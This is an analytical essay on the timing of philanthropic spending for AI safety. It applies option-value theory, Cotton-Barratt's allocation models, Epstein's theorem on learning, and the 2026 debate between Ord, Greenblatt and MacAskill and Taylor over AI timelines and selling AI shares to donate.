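According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, a planner has reason to wait only if they are uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse, and waiting will bring information. A funder who could get all the money back would have no reason to wait, because they could start now and cancel if the news was bad. If waiting teaches the funder nothing, it only delays the benefits.

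Suppose, ignoring interest, that a safety programme costs 100, none of it recoverable, and is equally likely to be worth 180 or 60. The funder will find out which after a delay. A funder who starts now pays 100 for something worth 120 on average, a net gain of 20, so the programme passes the usual test for going ahead. A funder who waits will start the programme only if it turns out to be worth 180. This gains 80 half the time and nothing otherwise, so waiting nets 40 on average.

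Waiting helps only in the bad case, which has a one-half chance of occurring. Avoiding the loss of 40 in that case is worth 20 on average. In the good case, the funder gains 80 either way, provided that the opportunity still exists. It may disappear during the delay if AI arrives first or the people who would have run the programme take other jobs. If the opportunity survives with probability p, waiting yields 40p on average, compared with 20 for funding now, so waiting is better only if p is above one half. With a 20 percent chance of losing the opportunity each year, waiting three years for the answer would be better than funding now, but waiting four would not.

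That one-half threshold changes easily with the example's numbers. If the good outcome were worth 260 instead of 180, acting now would net 60 and waiting 80p, so the opportunity would need a 75 percent chance of surviving. The programme is as likely to be bad as before, but the funder would lose more by missing a good one. Unreliable evidence also weakens the case for waiting. With the original values of 180 and 60, if the evidence is right only 80 percent of the time, the funder will sometimes start a bad programme and sometimes turn down a good one. Waiting then nets 28p, so the chance of survival must exceed 71 percent. If the evidence were right less than two thirds of the time, the programme would be worth more than 100 on average even after bad news, so the funder would go ahead regardless and gain nothing by waiting.

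### Two meanings of option value

Economists measure the advantage of waiting in two ways, which are easy to confuse. *Real option value*, from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment, is how much better the funder can do when waiting is allowed than when the choice is now or never. In the example, that is the larger of 20 and 40p, minus 20.

*Quasi-option value*, which comes from Arrow, Fisher and Henry, assumes that the funder waits, and compares waiting with and without news. A funder who waited and learned nothing would start the programme anyway if it were still available, netting 20p. With news, the funder would net 40p, so the quasi-option value is 20p.

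| Chance the opportunity survives | Net gain from waiting | Quasi-option value | Real option value | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 40 | 20 | 20 | Wait |
| 75% | 30 | 15 | 10 | Wait |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 0 | Either |
| 40% | 16 | 8 | 0 | Act now |

In the bottom row, the news would be worth 8 to a funder who had waited, but waiting is still a mistake. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) showed that the two measures are not equivalent, contrary to Fisher's argument. Fisher's algebra drops the terms for acting now, which is valid only if waiting would be the better choice both with news and without it. In the rows for 75 and 40 percent, a funder who expected no news would act at once, and the two measures differ.

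Under Traeger's rule, a planner should go ahead now only if the net gain exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to start later without news. At 40 percent survival, each of those values is 8, and their total of 16 is less than the net gain of 20, so the funder should act. Someone who argues for delay because "we'll know more next year" has identified a positive quasi-option value, but almost any useful evidence would create one, so this does not settle whether to wait.

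There is not much evidence about how large these values are in practice. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation problems, such as how to count the forest's value to the rest of the world. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, by contrast, the compensation people would have needed to decide immediately, instead of a year later with more information, was more than 75 percent of what they would pay in total. Only 158 people answered that survey, and neither result is much evidence about research grants.

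The same chapter explains that in climate policy, both acting and waiting can have irreversible effects. People often argue for delaying emissions cuts until the science is better because money spent on cuts can't be recovered, but some of the warming that happens in the meantime is also permanent. The same problem applies to AI. A safety funder who waits keeps the money but may lose the chance to prepare before AI arrives.

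### A programme whose value keeps changing

A funder usually learns what a programme is worth gradually, and its estimate moves up and down as evidence comes in. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solved this version of the problem for a firm that can pay a fixed cost at any time to get a project whose value drifts randomly. The firm should wait to invest until the value first reaches a trigger set above the cost.

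Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, compare the choice of trigger to a shop setting a price. A higher price earns more on each sale but loses some sales. Here, a higher trigger brings a larger gain but takes longer to reach, and the value may never get there. Let C be the cost, V the programme's value today and V* the trigger. A gain of 1, received when the value first reaches V*, is worth (V/V*)^β today. The exponent β is the positive solution of

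½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ − ρ = 0,

where σ is the volatility of the programme's value, α is its average growth rate and ρ is the discount rate. The funder chooses V* to maximize

(V* − C) × (V/V*)^β,

and the answer is

V* = C × β/(β − 1).

Today's value V has dropped out, so the funder would choose the same trigger wherever the value started.

A volatility of 0.3 means that the value typically moves by about 30 percent in a year, somewhat more than the stock market does. With that volatility, no average growth and a 5 percent interest rate, β is 5/3, and the funder should invest when the value reaches 2.5 times the cost. Such high triggers are not unusual. McDonald and Siegel found that with no average growth and a squared volatility equal to the interest rate, the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost.

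They also allowed for the chance that the opportunity suddenly becomes worthless, which is the part of their model most relevant to AI. If λ is the yearly hazard rate of losing the opportunity, the probability that it remains after t years is e^(−λt). Multiplying this by the ordinary discount factor, e^(−ρt), gives e^(−(ρ+λ)t), so the funder can use the same formula with ρ + λ in place of ρ. A 20 percent yearly hazard raises the effective discount rate from 5 to 25 percent and lowers the trigger from 2.5 to about 1.52 times the cost.

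The last column below gives the value of the opportunity when the programme costs 100 and is currently worth 100. The usual test would value the opportunity at zero.

| Yearly hazard of losing the opportunity | Invest when value reaches | Value of the opportunity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.50 × cost | 33 |
| 5% | 1.93 × cost | 24 |
| 10% | 1.72 × cost | 20 |
| 20% | 1.52 × cost | 15 |
| 50% | 1.33 × cost | 10 |

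Even at a 50 percent hazard, the funder should turn down programmes that are worth only slightly more than they cost, although these programmes pass the usual test.

A hazard increases the loss from excessive caution. If a programme is currently worth twice its cost and there is no hazard, waiting until it is worth 2.5 times its cost is the right choice, but it gains only 3 percent over investing at once. With a 20 percent hazard, the same policy loses 22 percent. A funder who isn't sure which case applies should lean towards investing in this programme now.

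### What the trigger assumes

The lower trigger depends on the assumption that AI's arrival ends the chance to start a new programme but does not reduce the value of a finished one. That assumption is plausible for a tested method of controlling AI systems, because people will need it when AI arrives. It is less plausible for a programme whose yearly benefits stop when AI arrives.

The yield needed to justify starting a programme depends heavily on whether its benefits continue after arrival. With no hazard, a programme costing 100 should start when it would yield 12.5 a year, because a permanent yield of 12.5 is worth 250 at 5 percent interest. With a 20 percent hazard, the required yield falls to 7.6 a year if the benefits continue after arrival. If they end at arrival, it rises to 38.1, about three times the no-hazard level, because the programme will probably not run for long.

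The formula also treats a programme as complete on the day the funder pays for it. If the programme takes two years to build and the hazard is AI's arrival, there is a one-third chance that AI comes first. To justify starting, the finished programme would have to be worth about 2.27 times its cost, ignoring interest during the two years. This reverses most of the drop from 2.5. A programme that delivers within months avoids most of this increase.

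A firm can sometimes infer a project's current value from market prices, but a safety funder has no such price and often learns little about a programme's value even after paying for it. The theory is therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to an exact multiple. It also describes a single all-or-nothing investment. When a funder can choose how much to spend, expected news can sometimes raise spending now, as it would in the three-stage example if returns diminished more sharply.

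### Other reasons to save

Funders also save to earn returns, or to have money available when it will do unusual good. Cook and Corlouer describe earlier research on "patient philanthropists", who invest now to give more later because they care almost as much about future benefits as about present ones. The 80,000 Hours interview page *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* summarizes Trammell's case for holding money until the points in history when it can do the most. Trammell doubted that COVID-19 was one of those points, because governments and less patient donors were already happy to spend on that kind of emergency.

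None of this requires the funder to learn anything. Someone who knew the arrival date and the best programmes might still invest for ten years first. In the 180-or-60 example, waiting can be right even though savings earn nothing. To separate the two motives, a funder can ask whether they would still hold back if their investments returned nothing, and whether they would if they expected no news. The same change can strengthen one motive and weaken the other. Higher returns encourage a patient philanthropist to keep saving, but in McDonald and Siegel's model a higher interest rate lowers the trigger for investing, because the firm also discounts the project's future benefits at that rate.

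The philosopher Will MacAskill argues for saving money for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. According to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a critical reply from 2026, he would still fund the good opportunities available now, which he puts at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The reply argues that there is room for far more, and gives American elections as one example, with $20 billion going into the 2026 campaign. Part of the dispute is about how many programmes are already above the trigger, which can't be determined from option theory.

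A master's thesis summarized in *Optimal Allocation of Spending on Existential Risk Reduction* models a philanthropist who lives forever and wants to maximize humanity's expected lifetime. At every moment the philanthropist can spend money to lower the current risk of extinction or leave it in a safe investment. The best policy is to spend nothing until the fund has grown past a certain threshold, then increase spending over time, eventually by about the same absolute amount each year. The initial delay lets the fund grow, though it might look like support for waiting to learn.

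Under this rule, the philanthropist starts spending when the fund is large enough, without having learned anything new about extinction risk. Since a safe investment grows predictably, the philanthropist could work out the starting date at the outset and write the whole policy as a fixed schedule. The thesis is likely to favour waiting too much, as its author points out, because spending in the model lowers the risk only at the moment it occurs. Safety research that stays useful for years would give the philanthropist more reason to start early.

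### When someone else can move first

A firm in McDonald and Siegel's model can wait safely, but waiting may not be safe if a competitor can take the project. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies this objection to a race to build AGI, using a model first posted in December 2025. Two players each decide when to deploy. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π, which rises as safety research continues. If it is safe, the player who deploys first gets a prize worth V and the other gets almost nothing. If it is unsafe, it causes a disaster in which each player loses D.

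The expected payoff from going first is

πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the payoff from letting the rival go first is

−(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a disaster is the same whichever player deploys first, so it cancels when a player compares going first with letting the rival go first. Going first is better whenever the prize V exceeds I/π, however bad the disaster would be. Suppose deployment costs 10, has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and causes each player a loss of 500 if it is unsafe. Each player would rather go first if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value for the player who does it only if the prize is worth more than 137.5. If the disaster loss were 1,000, the second threshold would rise to 262.5 and the first would stay at 12.5. Tan concludes that rivalry reduces the value of waiting to about zero.

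The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if one player holds back, the rival deploys at the same moment with the same chance of disaster, so one player's restraint makes nobody safer. If holding back led the rival to hold back too, π would keep rising and the disaster terms would no longer be equal. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which a large enough shared danger makes mutual restraint stable, but the players in that model choose before the race begins. Tan's result comes from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment. The AGI model does not calculate what the option to wait is worth as V fluctuates, which Tan leaves to future research.

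The players are AI developers or states, and safety funders are in a different position. Safety funders often gain by coming second, whereas a developer who does so loses the prize. In the 180-or-60 example, if another donor pays for the programme, the funder who waited gets the safety benefit and keeps the 100. That is a reason to wait, or at least to talk to the other donor.

The race among developers still affects funders by bringing AI's arrival closer, which raises the risk of losing their own opportunities. Some funders also have rivals with opposing aims, which is why influence over AI developers becomes more expensive over time in Cook and Corlouer's model. Even if AI is years away, a funder who waits a few months may lose the chance to reach a lawmaker before an industry lobbyist does, or to hire a researcher whom an AI company also wants.

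## The case for spending early

The case for spending early is that expecting AI too soon is easier to correct than expecting it too late. A funder who prepares for AI in 2045 has no time to correct the mistake if it arrives in 2028, whereas one who prepares for 2028 has seventeen more years to change course if it arrives in 2045, probably with many more people working on the problem.

Suppose a funder has one unit of money now. Some work helps only if AI comes early, and other work helps only if it comes late. If AI does not come early, new donors will spend another four units, all on preparing for late arrival. As in the three-stage example, the benefit is the square root of the money spent, but here only money spent on the scenario that happens counts.

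| Funder's choice now | Benefit if AI comes early | Benefit if AI comes late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare for early arrival | 1 | 2 |
| Prepare for late arrival | 0 | 2.24 |

Preparing for late arrival when AI arrives early causes a loss of 1, while the opposite mistake causes a loss of only 0.24. A funder who must pick one should therefore prepare for early arrival if its chance is above 19 percent. Without the new donors, the threshold would be 50 percent. A funder who can split the money should do so, and the later money raises the best share for early-arrival work. At a 20 percent chance of early arrival, that share is 6 percent if no more money is coming and 29 percent if four more units are.

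These figures assume that the new donors react when AI fails to come early. If they instead give to whatever organisations the first funder built up, and those organisations carry on with the same work, then preparing for early arrival yields nothing if AI comes late. The chance of early arrival would then have to exceed 69 percent to justify preparing for it. So the case for spending early also depends on feedback, meaning whether people later change course when AI hasn't come early.

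A fixed schedule can include the simplest version of that response, which is to plan different work for 2030 if AI has not arrived by then. But people who favour spending early usually expect their successors to do more, such as drop methods that failed and adapt to whichever companies are then in the lead. That requires reacting to signals and having money to spend. Funders who spend everything early give up the reserve that would let them react themselves, so they are relying on somebody else to have one.

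### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave the argument a formula. Cotton-Barratt notes that many people will be able to work on risks that come late, but "only we are in a position to mitigate early risks". The paper compares a little extra work on the problem of roughly human-level AI arriving "soon", meaning within 20 years of 2015, with the same amount of work on the problem of it arriving in the five decades after that.

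The formula assumes we don't know how hard AI safety is. Suppose the problem is equally likely to need 10 to 100 person-years of work, 100 to 1,000, or 1,000 to 10,000. Increasing the total from 100 person-years to 200 then raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, and so does increasing it from 1,000 to 2,000. Every doubling brings the same gain, so one extra person-year is worth a tenth as much when the total is ten times as large. In general, the value of a little extra work is proportional to 1/r, where r is the total work people will have done by the time they need the solution.

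Writing S for soon and L for later, the value of extra work on the soon problem relative to the later one is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, and n is how relevant work done today will turn out to be. The nearsightedness Ord describes affects n, because people can see more clearly what will help if AI comes soon than if it comes later. The last ratio is inverted because each extra unit of work is less valuable when the total is larger.

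Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the ratios. Eight of them estimated the first ratio after a discussion, and the other ratios have five estimates each. The fourth ratio in the table is for a second model.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability, soon to later | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
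| Total resources by the deadline, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done up to 2015, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the median estimates, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3, so extra work on the soon problem was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one, even though late arrival was estimated to be four and a half times as likely. The tenfold difference in resources is the main reason. If the later problem were going to receive only three times the resources, the two kinds of work would be about equally valuable.

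The first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. The second assumes the opposite extreme, in which work attracts more work and each field grows exponentially. If someone raises the total work ever done on a problem by 1 percent, it stays 1 percent higher for good. That 1 percent is worth the same whether the total at the deadline is 1,000 person-years or 100,000, so the date no longer matters. What matters is how much work already exists, because one extra unit is a bigger percentage of a small field than of a large one. The ratio becomes

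v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S),

where h is the work done so far. The medians give 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on the later problem is worth about half as much again as work on the soon problem.

Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models and hesitated to take either at face value. With so few estimates, one person's estimate can reverse the result. Replacing the median resource ratio of 10 with the lowest estimate, 1.4, cuts the first model's result from 3.3 to 0.46. Using the lowest estimate for every input gives 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. The paper's firmest conclusion was that neither kind of work beat the other by several orders of magnitude. It weakly favoured more work on early scenarios, as part of a portfolio of separate efforts.

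Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people avoid this work because few want to spend twenty years on something that will probably look like a waste afterwards, whatever its actual value. Someone who correctly gives early arrival a 1 percent chance will still most likely not see it happen.

### The debate in 2026

People now argue mostly about whether to plan for the next few years or for the decade or more after that. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay from Forethought, which researches the transition to very advanced AI, Ord argued that nobody should plan around either. Experts disagree so much, Ord wrote, that a reasonable person's timeline has to be broad. Ord's own timeline was for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. It had a median of 2038 and an 80 percent range from 3 to 100 years away.

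Ord accepted that people should hedge by giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. Ord strongly recommended this to governments, universities and civil society, but suspected that people already working on AI risk had gone beyond hedging and were betting on early arrival.

Part of Ord's reason was that slow projects can be worth doing despite a sizeable chance of being too late. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, from planning it to readers acting on it. Ord gave transformative AI a one-in-five chance of coming within five years, so a book would keep 80 percent of its value. Many people's best option is several times better than their second best, so a 20 percent cut would not change which one they should choose. Ord guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have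 an impact, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. Some slow projects also grow. More than 10,000 people have joined Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, since Ord and MacAskill founded it in 2009.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with much of this in a comment on the essay but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. Greenblatt put the chance of full automation of AI research and development at about 25 percent within two and a half years and 50 percent within five. That milestone differs from Ord's, but if a book has to come out before it to be useful, the book keeps half its value instead of 80 percent. Under the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, the book would probably come out too late.

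Greenblatt's other main reason was *leverage*, or how much a unit of effort improves the outcome given a particular arrival date. Early scenarios are more neglected, as Cotton-Barratt had argued. They are also easier to plan for, because less will have changed by then, and Greenblatt thinks people reason better about things that are close and concrete. Early arrival is also more dangerous, and Greenblatt believes most kinds of work achieve more when the danger is greater. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt said it was similarly reasonable to focus on pessimistic scenarios "because that's where a lot of the risk lives".

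Greenblatt's 25 percent means the odds are three to one against arrival in the next two and a half years. If today's work is equally relevant to both periods, Cotton-Barratt's first formula implies that extra work on the early period is more valuable as long as the later one would receive more than three times as much work in total. That is easy to believe in a fast-growing field.

### Does leverage really favour short timelines?

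Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, questioned the leverage argument in January, before Ord's essay came out. It compares three dates for the full automation of AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It grants that early scenarios are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI taking over. But longer timelines give safety funders and researchers time to build up money and staff and to understand the problem better. MacAskill and Taylor put the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25 percent a year. Growth at those rates would multiply the community's resources by two to six between 2027 and 2035.

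Growth in resources can favor either spending early or waiting. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, a larger field makes each extra unit of work less valuable, and this was the main reason to prefer early scenarios. For a planner deciding when to use their own resources, growth is a reason to wait if those resources grow faster than everyone else's. If a funder's money and the field's total both grow sixfold, the funder's share stays the same, and with logarithmic returns they would gain almost nothing by waiting. MacAskill and Taylor acknowledge that governments and other donors are likely to spend more if timelines are longer, leaving fewer great opportunities.

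They also point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world would then go well, so the impact of work to prevent one is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. To estimate that value, each multiplied the chances of avoiding other failures, such as a handful of people seizing control or a catastrophic war. Taylor's figures for 2027, 2035 and 2045 were 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14, and MacAskill's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Both thought that the world would be less prepared for a sudden change in 2027, and that authoritarian countries would have more influence by 2045.

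By these estimates, cutting takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. The estimates are fragile, and MacAskill and Taylor say that on a different day they could easily have found the future most valuable on the shortest timeline.

Forethought's advice depends on what a person has to offer. Researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once probably have the most leverage if timelines are short, because skilled people will be scarce. Money is harder to use quickly, since new organisations need time to hire and train. Forethought therefore suggests that funders trying to prevent a takeover focus on timelines closer to 2035. For work on making the future better if no takeover happens, it tentatively suggests 2045, because survival is more likely on longer timelines.

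This leaves less disagreement with Greenblatt than the title suggests, and what remains is mainly about money. Both would have most experienced safety researchers prepare for early arrival. Greenblatt named work on "better futures" as the basis for the best counterargument, but doubted that such work should take up a large part of the field's effort or that it has more leverage on longer timelines.

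### Selling AI shares to donate now

That dispute matters most to people who own shares in companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI and plan to give much of the money to AI safety. Some AI safety advocates have urged them to sell shares and donate most of that money now. These advocates expect a lot of new money within a year or two, as employees become able to sell their shares, and think good projects are going unfunded in the meantime. An early grant can help an organisation grow so it can use more money later. Relationships with lawmakers also take years to build and will probably cost more once AI becomes a major election issue.

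Advocates of early spending add that shares in AI companies are likely to rise most if AI arrives quickly. A shareholder who waits would therefore be richest when there is the least time to use the money.

*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* makes a similar case to large donors in general. MacAskill had suggested that a large donor might give away 5 percent of their current philanthropic budget by the end of 2029, and the reply proposes 30 to 50 percent. The reply assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all philanthropic spending that year. For example, a donor might be able to give $1 billion now and supply half of the year's total. If they wait until their investment has grown tenfold, they will have $10 billion. But other donors, who are waiting to give $100 billion a year, also hold AI shares, so the annual total will have grown to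 about $1 trillion and the first donor's share will have fallen from 50 percent to 1 percent.

The example shows why a high return alone is not a reason to wait. Under this assumption, waiting is better only if the donor's investments grow faster than the field's spending. The example also assumes that the new donors will fund the same things and spend their money immediately. If most of them give to hospitals or keep holding their shares, the donor who waited will still be an important funder of AI safety.

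In the Forethought podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson set out the case for waiting. They think a donor who takes advanced AI seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times. They also argue that AGI is not a deadline for spending, because once AI can fully substitute for human workers, a foundation could expand a project without slow hiring, and so make good use of far more money than it can today. But they acknowledge that new money might crowd out donors who wait, and they think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

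The expected return is also in dispute. A reader commenting on *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* thought 50 to 100 percent a year was reasonable for funds that invest in AI. The reader estimated that AI and its supply chains make up about 3 percent of the world's capital, so investors would make about 30 times their money if that share grew to nearly all of it. Dickens, who generally assumes a 5 percent return after inflation, was unimpressed by the funds' past performance because other investors can see it too, so share prices should already reflect it.

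Another objection to selling, which does not depend on the return, is that a donor will probably know more about the best projects in a year and may then regret having given the money away. In an invented example, a donor values a dollar for their favourite project now as much as $1.70 for the same project in a year. But they might find a better project by then, so $1.40 that they could give to anything in a year is worth as much to them as $1.70 tied to today's favourite. They should wait if they expect a return of more than 40 percent, whereas without the chance of learning the threshold would be 70 percent. Those who favour giving now reply that much of this knowledge comes from funding projects and watching how they go.

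Some sceptics think the field does not lack money. One argued that large foundations could already spend several times more than they do, but are held back by caution and a shortage of people who can assess grants. If so, giving those foundations more money will achieve little, although a donor who can find and assess projects personally could still do a lot of good. Others doubt that the wave of new money will arrive on time, because they expected one after a 2023 public statement about extinction risk from AI and were disappointed.

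Selling shares and giving the money away are separate decisions. A shareholder in a private AI company may have to wait months or years for a chance to sell. Someone who sells when they can and buys shares in public companies such as Nvidia or Google would keep much of their exposure to AI and could give quickly if a good opportunity came up.

### How well the work transfers

In Cotton-Barratt's models, work on the soon problem and work on the later problem are independent. In practice, a project aimed at one date usually does some good at another, and this affects which date people should aim for.

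Let E be the value of a unit of well-aimed work in the early scenario, weighted by the chance of that scenario, and let L be the same for the late one. Suppose that work aimed at early arrival is a fraction s as useful as late-aimed work if AI comes late, and that late-aimed work is a fraction t as useful as early-aimed work if AI comes early. A unit aimed early is worth E + sL, and a unit aimed late is worth L + tE. Aiming early is better when

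E/L > (1 − s)/(1 − t).

The fractions in this table are illustrations, not anyone's estimates.

| Assumption | s | t | Aim early if E/L exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No transfer either way | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Early-aimed work transfers better | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| Late-aimed work transfers better | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.75 |

Cotton-Barratt's two models gave E/L values of 3.3 and 0.66. With no transfer, these values lead to different conclusions about where to aim. In the second row of the table, both support aiming early, and in the third they lead to different conclusions again.

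Greenblatt assumes something like the second row. He expects work explicitly focused on short timelines "to transfer pretty well" to longer ones, while transfer in the other direction seems worse. A team that spends 2027 building tools to monitor AI agents will still have its skills in 2035, even if the tools are obsolete, but a degree course that ends in 2031 is little help if AI arrives in 2028. Forethought agrees that urgent work builds a research community that can later work on other problems, but warns that some slow work, such as developing an AI safety field in China, loses value if people put it off.

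Ord is less confident that early-aimed work will keep its value. By 2035 there may be different leading companies and a different political climate, so plans built around today's executives and officials may be useless. People who have spent years warning that AI is about to transform the world may also have lost credibility. In that case s could even be negative for some projects. As a possible example, another reader of Greenblatt's comment said that AI companies have used the prospect of early arrival to justify racing to the frontier.

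People who want shareholders to sell now assume that the organisations the proceeds fund will still be useful if AI takes another ten years. MacAskill's plan instead relies on money invested for later remaining useful if AI arrives sooner than expected. The donor must then be able to access the money and find something worth spending it on in time.

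## Whether expecting news should lower or raise spending now

Both sides of the dispute over AI shares expect people to know more later. Depending on the problem, expecting to learn a lot can be a reason for a funder to spend less until they have learned it, or to spend more today.

News does at least improve the funder's prospects. A single planner who gets free evidence and interprets it correctly can't expect to do worse because of it, since they could always ignore it. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, follows the statistician David Blackwell in using this idea to define one source as more informative than another if every possible user would do at least as well with it. But the funder can't infer much about timing from this. Lange and Treich (2008), in *Uncertainty, learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy*, conclude that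 learning always raises welfare but is no general argument for either raising or lowering emissions today.

The guarantee covers only one planner. If public news that AI is close made rival developers race harder, everyone could end up worse off.

### A crash programme or a slow one

Suppose a funder has a budget of 1, spends x now and keeps the rest, M = 1 − x. The money spent now helps whenever AI arrives. Later, the funder can put the reserve into a crash programme, which helps only if AI is near, or a slow one, which helps only if AI is far off. The two cases are equally likely. If spending an amount x achieves u(x), the total is

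u(x) + u(useful reserve),

where the useful reserve is the part that went to the right programme.

Without news, the funder does best to split the reserve evenly, which wastes half of it. News that is always right prevents this waste. The table shows the best share of the budget to spend now for three kinds of returns, including when the news is right 80 percent of the time.

| Value of spending x | No news | News right 80% of the time | News always right |
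| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| √x | 67% | 60% | 50% |
| log x | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −1/x | 41% | 43% | 50% |

The last row describes work for which spending almost nothing is disastrous, but spending a lot achieves little more than spending a moderate amount.

News has two opposing effects on the value of an extra unit of reserve. With news, the whole unit goes to the right programme instead of half of it, which by itself would double the unit's value. But that programme already has twice as much money as it would have had without news, so one more unit there is less useful. With square-root returns, doubling a programme's money divides the value of the next unit by 1.41, so news makes an extra unit of reserve 1.41 times as valuable. With logarithmic returns, the divisor is 2 and news leaves the value unchanged. With −1/x, the divisor is 4 and news halves the value.

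In this example, a funder who expects news should therefore spend less now if doubling a programme's money cuts the value of the next unit by less than half. The returns that Cook and Corlouer guessed for yearly spending narrowly meet this condition. With their exponent of 0.3 for research, the prospect of perfect news lowers spending now from 57 to 50 percent. With their exponent of 0.2 for influence, spending now falls from 54 to 50 percent.

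At the other extreme, early and late work might each be useless without the other, like the storeys of Ord's skyscraper. If the scarcer of the two limits the result, the best first-stage share rises from 33 percent without news to 50 percent with it. News makes later work more productive, so more early work is needed to match it.

Getting the direction wrong does surprisingly little harm here. A funder who sets first-stage spending as though no news were coming, but reacts perfectly when it comes, loses nothing with logarithmic returns. With square-root or −1/x returns, this funder does as well as the best planner would with about 3 percent less money. A funder who never reacts does only as well as the best planner would with 25 to 31 percent less money.

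A funder can also do worse by overreacting. With square-root returns, moving the whole reserve on a signal that is right less than 71 percent of the time is worse than ignoring the signal. With the other two kinds of returns, moving the whole reserve on any imperfect signal is ruinous, because the programme that matters may get nothing.

### Epstein's theorem

Epstein proved a general version of the test. Let V(M, p) be the most the funder can expect to achieve with a reserve M when they think AI is near with probability p. The marginal value of the reserve, V_M, is what one more unit would add. A funder who starts at p = ½ and then gets news moves to a higher or lower p, but the average of the possible new values is still ½. More informative news spreads those values further apart.

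If V_M is a convex function of p, meaning that it curves upwards, spreading out the beliefs raises its average. The reserve is then worth more at the margin, and the funder should spend less now. If V_M is concave, the funder should spend more now. If it is neither, expecting some kinds of news will raise spending now and expecting other kinds will lower it.

In the crash-or-slow example, V_M is proportional to

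√(p² + (1 − p)²) with square-root returns,

1 with logarithmic returns, and

(√p + √(1 − p))² with −1/x.

All three equal 1 when the funder is certain. At p = ½ they are 0.71, 1 and 2. The first is convex, the second flat and the third concave, which gives the three directions in the table.

An equivalent question is whether a bigger reserve makes the news more valuable. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) proved that a change in someone's options makes information more valuable exactly when it makes their best expected payoff more convex in their beliefs. In the example, perfect news adds 0.29√M with square-root returns, which grows with the reserve. With logarithmic returns, it adds the same amount whatever the reserve. With −1/x, it adds 1/M, so it is worth most to a funder who kept little and can't afford to waste half of it.

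Epstein applied the theorem to several problems that help show when the usual intuition is reliable. It is most reliable for all-or-nothing commitments, such as the programme worth 180 or 60. Someone who commits can't use later news, so more informative news doesn't change the payoff from committing and can only make waiting more attractive.

It also holds for a planner deciding how much farmland to turn into roads. Today's choice limits how much farmland there can be later but has no other effect on later benefits, so the more the planner expects to learn, the less they should pave now. But only news that might change a decision matters. If the planner would leave the remaining farms alone after either of two possible reports, it makes no difference whether they can tell the reports apart. Similarly, a funder has no reason to hold back money for a forecast that might move from 2045 to 2050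 if they would make the same grants either way.

In a third problem, a firm can order equipment early at a low price or later at a higher one. A safety team booking computing time faces a similar choice. Suppose the team will need either 10 or 30 units next year, with equal odds, and each unit it needs is worth 3. A unit costs 1 now and 1.6 later. If the team won't learn its needs before it is too late to order more, it should book all 30 now, because the last 20 units are worth 30 on average and cost 20. If it will learn in time, it should book 10 now and buy the other 20 later only if it needs them, which costs 16 on average instead of 20. The prospect of news therefore cuts the early order by two thirds. Early and late units are equally useful here, so expecting news gives the team no reason to order more now.

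In Epstein's other two problems, the effect can go either way. In one, a person divides their wealth among three periods and will get news about the return on savings. The effect depends on *relative risk aversion*, which is the percentage by which the value of the next unit falls when the amount rises by 1 percent. It is ½ for √x, 1 for log x and 2 for −1/x. Better news raises first-period savings if relative risk aversion is below 1, lowers them if it is above 1, and has no effect at exactly 1, as in the crash-or-slow table.

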